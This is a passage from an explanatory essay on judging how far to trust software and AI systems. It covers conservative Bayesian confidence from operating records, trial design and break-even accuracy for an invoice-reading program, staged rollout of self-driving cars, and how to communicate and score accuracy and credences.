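Clean results from the old version reduce the second possibility but not the third, since an almost perfect version would have produced them too. In their example, the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. If the evaluator is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If the evaluator is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million, and if 80% sure, about 170 million, more than twice as many as the old version needed. The evaluator had a direct belief that the old version met its goal, but has only the weaker belief that the new one is no worse.

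An extremely good record for the old version can count against the new one. Zhao and colleagues call this case "too good to be true". Their formula gives this result for the invoice reader when *T* and φ are both 0.9, *e* and *r* are the same as before, no lower limit is set on the old version's failure rate, and the new version has had no trials.

| Clean invoices with the old version | Guaranteed confidence in the new version |
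|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 2,000 | 85% |
| 10,000 | 75% |
| 30,000 | 28% |

A version with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would probably have made a mistake in 30,000 invoices, so the clean run suggests that the old version was better than that. Under the least favourable prior, the old version is that good only if the new version is worse, which means the clean run lowers confidence in the new version. This happens because the buyer has said so little about the new version, and the buyer can prevent it by also defending some direct belief about that version.

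Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) include such a belief in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*. They consider an unchanged self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions in the same city. Difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and they use this difference to support 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. They also assume 80% confidence, for each season separately, that the car fails in at most 1 driving situation in 10,000. After 200 failure-free summer trials, the confidence that its summer failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 is 84.4% with no winter record and about 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter trials. Further winter results add less and less. They report that 1,000 winter trials can replace about 120 summer ones.

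The paper omits the proof, and its starting figure is slightly higher than the 82.7% that the basic formula gives for the same summer beliefs and 200 clean trials. Its figures are therefore better used as an illustration than as a fixed rate for converting an old system's record into confidence in a new one. They still show a reasonable compromise between discarding the old record and treating it as the new system's own.

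For gradual changes, Jøsang and Ismail offer a simpler rule that multiplies the weight of every earlier result by a fixed factor whenever a new one arrives. With a factor of 0.99, the whole record never counts for more than 100 observations. The rule works poorly when a seller replaces the program overnight, because the new version's first results are added to a total that still comes mostly from the old one.

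A history of improvement doesn't solve the problem either. Zhao and colleagues point out that a system can become more reliable on average while some updates make it worse, and a forecast based on the trend won't reveal a bad update until the next failure. The invoice buyer can do better than either rule if it has kept 3,000 old invoices with their correct amounts and the seller hasn't used them for training. It can run the new version on all of them, which tests that version directly, without assuming it is at least as good as the old one.

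### Where the prior confidence comes from

The strongest objection to the conservative method is that *T* has no objective source. The method assumes the worst case for everything except *T*, which it takes as given. In the earlier table, the number of trials needed ranges from 830 to 5,710 depending on *T*, so an evaluator who wants to approve a system could set *T* to 0.9.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing *T* on how often similar systems that passed similar checks proved free of serious faults after long use, then lowering the figure to be prudent. As with carefully developed software, there are rarely enough comparable systems to count. To defend a *T* of 0.9 with 95% confidence, the buyer would need 29 comparable programs in a row that met the goal. Checking each program would take about 30,000 clean invoices, or about 870,000 in all.

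Salako and Zhao mention other grounds for prior confidence, including formal analysis of the program's code and a strict reliability requirement during its development. Formal analysis can be strong evidence when the code is simple. A requirement is much weaker evidence, since it shows only what the developers intended.

A better reply is to change the system so that a high *T* is easier to defend. Like Bloomfield and Rushby, Zhao and colleagues propose adding a simpler safety system that engineers can verify. If the buyer added the check against purchase orders, *T* would be its confidence that the program and the check together let through an amount a hundred times too large on at most 1 invoice in 10,000. The main remaining doubts would be about missing or incorrect purchase orders, which the buyer can look for in its own files.

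Choosing a supposedly neutral prior doesn't remove the need for judgment. A uniform prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so it gives only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Few people who use it would defend that belief about a carefully built program. The prior's exact shape also affects how much testing is required. Salako and Muhammad calculated how many failure-free trials would be needed to support a 99% chance that a program handles the next 46 demands correctly. With the full uniform prior, the answer was 4,602. When they kept only the probability that this prior gave to each of three ranges of failure rates, and assumed the worst case for everything else, the answer rose to 46,861. The exact shape of the uniform prior, which an evaluator might have chosen for convenience, had therefore reduced the required testing by about nine-tenths.

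Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that evaluators using the conservative method still face the problem of stating their beliefs, and suggest that future versions could accept a range for each probability. The buyer can already do something similar. Instead of choosing *T*, it can calculate how confident it would need to have been at the start for the results to justify 95% confidence now.

| Clean invoices | Lowest *T* that gives 95% confidence |
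|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 89% |
| 3,000 | 56% |
| 5,000 | 17% |

Two managers who disagree about the program can then see whether their disagreement matters. If one would start at 60% and the other at 90%, 1,000 clean invoices would satisfy only the second, but 3,000 would satisfy both. The buyer could collect those results while introducing the program in stages.

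## Deciding how far to rely on the system at first

The buyer has not yet tested the invoice reader on the buyer's own invoices, but expects it to be right 74% of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on how much a correct entry saves and how much a wrong one costs.

### The break-even accuracy

Suppose a correct entry saves 2 in clerks' time and a wrong one costs 8 to find and put right. With accuracy *a*, the expected gain per invoice is

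2*a* − 8(1 − *a*) = 10*a* − 8,

which is positive only if *a* is above 80%. In general, the break-even accuracy is the cost of a wrong entry divided by the sum of that cost and the saving from a correct one. At 74%, the buyer would lose 0.6 per invoice, or 150 a month on 250 invoices.

Because the gain rises in a straight line with accuracy, only the prior's mean matters if the buyer has to decide immediately. If the buyer can test first, the prior's width also matters. A buyer who was already certain that the accuracy was 74% would not change that estimate after any trial.

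The cost of errors can matter as much as the program's accuracy. If the check against purchase orders reduced the average cost of a wrong entry from 8 to 5, the break-even accuracy would fall to 71%, and the program would be worth using. A rare but expensive fault has the opposite effect. On printed invoices, which the program reads with 95% accuracy, the expected gain is 1.5 per invoice. An additional error that occurred on 1 invoice in 1,000 and cost 1,500 would cancel that gain.

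### Refuse, restrict or test

The buyer receives about 100 printed and 150 handwritten invoices a month. The table compares its options, using the seller's accuracy for each kind.

| Option | Expected gain per month |
|---|---|
| Refuse the program | 0 |
| Use it for every invoice | −150 |
| Use it only for printed invoices | 150 |
| Check 50 entries by hand, then use it for every invoice if at least 42 are correct | 23 |

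The threshold of 42 comes from counting the prior as 20 observations. After 42 correct readings in 50, the estimate is (14.8 + 42)/70, or 81.1%, while 41 would leave it at 79.7%. Under the prior, the program has only a 23% chance of reaching 42, so the average gain from this option is small. Having a second clerk confirm the 50 amounts would cost about 100, which the buyer would need more than four months to earn back.

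Using the program only for printed invoices is clearly better, as long as sorting costs less than 0.6 per invoice. It is also fairly safe, since accuracy on printed invoices would have to fall 15 points below the seller's figure before the buyer lost money.

The comparison also shows a flaw in the 42-out-of-50 rule. A program that is right 80% of the time overall and 95% of the time on print is right only 70% of the time on handwriting. The buyer would lose money on handwritten invoices, and the program's higher accuracy on printed ones would hide the loss. If the buyer can separate the two kinds, the program has to reach 80% on each.

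The better plan is therefore to use the program for printed invoices now and test it on 50 handwritten ones while clerks keep entering those amounts. The seller's 60% counts as about 9 observations, given the same 15-point uncertainty about handwriting that justified a weight of 20 overall. The program would again need to read 42 of the 50 correctly, and the chance of that is about 9%, so the buyer may reasonably put off the test until the seller releases a better version.

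### Why the trial rule comes first

A buyer without a rule could check the results after every invoice and stop as soon as the estimate reached 80%, which would take only six correct readings at the start. A program that is right 74% of the time has only a 7% chance of reading 42 or more of 50 invoices correctly, but a 38% chance of bringing the estimate to 80% at some point during the trial. The Beta formula gives the same estimate however the buyer decided to stop, but the stopping rule affects how often a poor program gets through.

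The buyer can end the trial after nine wrong readings, because the program can then no longer reach 42 correct ones. Stopping early doesn't change any program's chance of passing.

The buyer should also choose the size of the trial in advance. With 50 invoices, a program that is right 88% of the time has a 14% chance of failing the trial. Using 100 invoices, with a pass mark of 82, reduces that chance to 3%. Extending the trial only if the first 50 results are poor would give the program a second chance that the calculation doesn't include.

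The rule has to cover the test conditions as well as the count. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) warns that a road-testing campaign can mislead if the developer changes the software partway through or drives only "easy" miles. The buyer can guard against both problems by recording the program's version and drawing the invoices at random before anyone looks at them.

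### When only use can settle the question

Self-driving cars are harder to judge, because no affordable trial can establish how often they kill people. Koopman and Wagner describe a circular problem in which only large-scale use can resolve the uncertainty about a car's safety, but nobody can justify large-scale use while the uncertainty remains. Traditional safety engineering requires the first unit to be safe enough for the whole production run. Koopman and Wagner doubt that developers can show that a car that depends on machine learning meets this requirement.

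Their answer is *Positive Trust Balance*. Before deployment, the developer must show that the car can reasonably be expected to be safe enough, for instance at least as safe as a human driver. The developer can start with less confidence in that expectation than traditional methods require, provided it commits strictly to learning from the car's use. The approach has four parts.

The first part is validation, which means as much analysis, simulation and testing as is practical. Koopman and Wagner imagine a developer with 10 million miles of road tests and 100 million miles of recorded driving, which it uses to simulate 10 billion more. Even this would miss many rare events. Suppose there are 100 kinds of dangerous event, each occurring about once in 100 million miles. The recorded driving would probably miss 37 of them, yet together those 37 would occur about once every 2.7 million miles.

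The second part is engineering rigour. The developer follows established standards for the conventional software and avoids known mistakes in the rest, such as training the system on the validation data. The third part is feedback from use. The developer tracks warning signs and investigates near misses, because waiting for several fatal crashes before fixing a fault is unacceptable. If near misses are much more common than crashes, the developer can learn from them before many people are hurt.

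The fourth part is a safety culture, which has to keep developers from using the other three as excuses. A developer with a poor culture might set a low standard for the first release and promise to fix the faults in later updates. Koopman and Wagner say their approach does not allow this argument.

The proposal is sensible about what testing can achieve, but it gives no figure for how much uncertainty is tolerable at launch. It also makes the decision depend on what the developer does after launch, which an evaluator can't observe in advance. The evaluator can turn some of those actions into obligations. For example, the invoice buyer could require the seller to report, within a week, every serious error found at any customer. The buyer could also track its own near misses by counting the payments that the purchase-order check holds back.

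### Letting use grow with the record

Feedback is most useful if the early exposure is small. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this argument about aircraft. Tests before certification are too short to show that an aircraft type will be safe for its whole life, but together with good development methods, they may support a prediction about the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying. Six months without a failure then help to justify the next six with a larger fleet.

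*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives a method for planning the growth of a fleet. It uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate the probability of a mishap during a limited amount of future operation. The *confidence horizon* is how much further the system can operate before that probability reaches the accepted limit, and each period without a mishap extends it.

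A simple version for the invoice reader shows the mechanism. Suppose the buyer is confident to degree *T* that the program and the purchase-order check together can never let through an amount a hundred times too large. If they can, they do so on a proportion *q* of invoices. After *r* clean invoices, the chance of at least one such payment in the next *n* is

(1 − *T*)(1 − *q*)^*r* [1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*] / [*T* + (1 − *T*)(1 − *q*)^*r*].

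The buyer doesn't know *q*, so it uses the value that makes this chance largest. With *T* = 90%, an accepted risk of 5% and 250 clean invoices, the buyer can process about 750 more. The worst *q* is then about 1 in 500. At that rate, the buyer would often see no errors in 250 invoices but would usually see at least one in 750. If those 750 are also clean, the buyer has 1,000 clean invoices and can process 3,000 more in the next stage.

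A clerk needs to check every payment for the first 250 invoices, because with no record the worst-case risk is 10%, which is above the limit. Later, 3,000 invoices would last the buyer a year at its present volume, but only three months if it used the program at four offices of the same size. Bishop and colleagues point out that the horizon in calendar time therefore grows more slowly for a growing fleet than for one of constant size, and that a decision-maker can control the risk by limiting the fleet's growth. They expect this to be easier for a few trucks in a mine than for millions of cars sold to the public, which drive in much less predictable conditions.

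Clean results with printed invoices can't justify moving on to handwritten ones in this way. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues could treat safe driving in winter as evidence of safety in summer only because they were already confident that summer was no more dangerous, whereas the buyer has evidence that handwriting is harder than print.

### Who bears the early risk

In a talk, *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), Koopman argues that bootstrapping exposes other road users to undue risk when the case for continuing rests on crash-free mileage, and that relying on arguments that a system is "probably perfect" does the same. Gradually releasing a software update also exposes them to undue risk if the developer's evidence of safety is that nothing has gone wrong yet.

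In the invoice example, both later stages carry a worst-case risk of about 5%, but the first of these has 750 invoices and the second has 3,000. So the risk per invoice is about four times as high in the first. The calculation assumes that the 90% is justified. If the developer has overestimated it, the first people exposed will suffer for the mistake.

Bishop and colleagues can reply that their method keeps the total risk within a limit someone has accepted. This is a good defence for the invoice buyer, which is risking its own money, but a much weaker one for a car, because the pedestrians around it haven't accepted the risk. Koopman instead proposes bootstrapping on the safety case, the documented argument that the car is safe. An unexpected event would be a reason to revise the argument, even if nobody was hurt. This would catch some dangers earlier, but the first users would still be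 exposed to any that the argument had missed.

### What the operating record leaves out

All these methods depend on the quality of the reported results. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) examines what happens when a record counts failures but omits their type. Its example is a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre.

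An evaluator who has seen no failures needs the same number of successes for 95% confidence whether or not they record failure types. After one failure, an evaluator who ignores its type can regain 95% confidence with enough further successes. In one case, an evaluator who records the type needs about a thousand times as many, and in another no number is enough.

An evaluator who knows only the total number of failures can miss some unfavourable explanations for them. For example, an evaluator may be confident that a good monitor rarely fails, but not have ruled out that a good monitor never fails in one particular way. If the monitor then fails in that way, the least favourable explanation is that it isn't a good monitor. An evaluator who knows only that one failure occurred doesn't consider this explanation, so their conclusion looks cautious but is too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad recommend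 calculating the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest.

Their analysis assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct, which can be hard to ensure. When a monitor makes a car brake, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so someone has to simulate it. Invoices are easier to check, but clerks can still overlook errors. If they missed a quarter of them, a program that was right 74% of the time would appear right about 80% of the time, just enough to pass. The buyer should record whether each wrong amount was too high, too low or missing, and plant some errors to measure how many the clerks find.

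### Telling people how accurate the system is

The clerks who work with the program will form their own opinion of it, and what the buyer tells them affects that opinion. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, ran large randomised experiments in which lay people made predictions, saw a model's predictions and could then change their own. The researchers varied the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people then observed. They measured trust by how often people switched to the model's answer and by what people said about it. Both stated and observed accuracy affected trust, and the effect of the stated figure could depend on what people had observed.

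*Misplaced Trust* (2020) noted that there was still no conclusive evidence on whether information about a model's performance is useful, or to whom. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) added a third figure, the model's confidence in each prediction. Confidence affected whether people believed a prediction, but stated and observed accuracy generally had more influence on whether they followed it and how much they said they trusted the model, especially once they had seen how it performed.

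A clerk's first impressions may therefore matter a lot, and they can be misleading. The program would have about a 60% chance of reading ten printed invoices in a row correctly, and a clerk who had just seen it do so might stop checking the handwritten ones. The buyer should give clerks the separate figures for print and handwriting, because the brochure's 88% is not the accuracy for either.

*Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) argues that telling people how reliable a system is does more good than trying to make the system morally trustworthy. The paper discusses a program in Allegheny County that scores reports of child mistreatment to help staff decide which ones to investigate. A second number showing how reliable each score is might help staff tell accurate scores from inaccurate ones, whereas giving the program moral feelings would not. A score of 18 out of 20 with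 80% confidence calls for a different response from the same score with 20% confidence.

They concede that moral trust is useful when someone has no record of doing a task. For example, you might let a considerate partner cut your hair for the first time because you expect them to be careful. They think this doesn't apply to machine learning, since developers train the programs on data with known answers and can measure how reliable the programs are. But the developer's data can differ from the user's, which is the problem the invoice buyer faces.

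Dorsch and Deroy's proposal also conflates two kinds of score. They suggest the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds. They call this the model's confidence, but it is one score for the whole model, so it can't help staff decide which individual predictions to doubt. For that, staff need a probability for each prediction, which Dorsch and Deroy also mention.

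Such probabilities would be very useful to the invoice buyer if they were *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of the entries marked 90% were correct, and likewise at other levels. The buyer could then apply the break-even rule to each entry, accepting those above 80% and sending the rest to a clerk. The buyer would first have to check the calibration on its own invoices, because a program's probabilities can be too high for unfamiliar handwriting.

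### Scoring the evaluator's own judgments

An evaluator who says there is a 90% chance that a product will meet its claim can be overconfident too. In *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, Ferrario (2024) asks when such a degree of belief, or *credence*, is justified. For Ferrario, a credence is correct if it equals the objective probability that the system is trustworthy, and justified if it comes from an assessment process that tends to produce credences close to that probability. A lucky guess can therefore be correct without being justified. This account concerns the reliability of the way people assess the program, whereas computational reliabilism concerns the reliability of the program's computations.

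The objective probability is difficult to define for a single product. Ferrario imagines many copies of a system used in different places and a minimum standard that each copy either meets or fails. For a sepsis model, the probability would be its chance of meeting the standard at a given hospital. Nobody knows this number exactly, and most evaluators see only whether a product ended up meeting its claim.

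Ferrario gives two scores for a credence *c* when the objective probability is *r*, the linear score 1 − |*c* − *r*| and the Brier score 1 − (*c* − *r*)². Both are highest when *c* equals *r*. An evaluator who doesn't know *r* can replace it with the outcome, 1 if the product met its claim and 0 if it didn't, but should use only the Brier score in that case. Suppose 70% of products of a certain kind meet their claims. An evaluator who says 70% each time gets an average linear score of 0.58, while one who always says 100% gets 0.70. The Brier score correctly ranks the first evaluator higher, at 0.79 to 0.70.

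Suppose the buyer has written down a probability for each of its last ten software purchases.

| Probability given | Products | Met their claim | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 0.76 |

The buyer's average is 0.715. Saying 60% every time would have scored 0.76, so its extra confidence in the first five products lowered its score. With so few products, this could be bad luck, since a well-calibrated evaluator who gave each of five products a 90% chance would see three or fewer succeed about 8% of the time. The buyer can build a longer record by also predicting smaller things, such as how many of the next 50 handwritten invoices a program will read correctly, and scoring those predictions.

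The record also omits every product the buyer rejected, so it can show that the buyer is too easily convinced but not that the buyer is too skeptical. To check for this, the buyer could occasionally run a rejected program on old invoices with known amounts.
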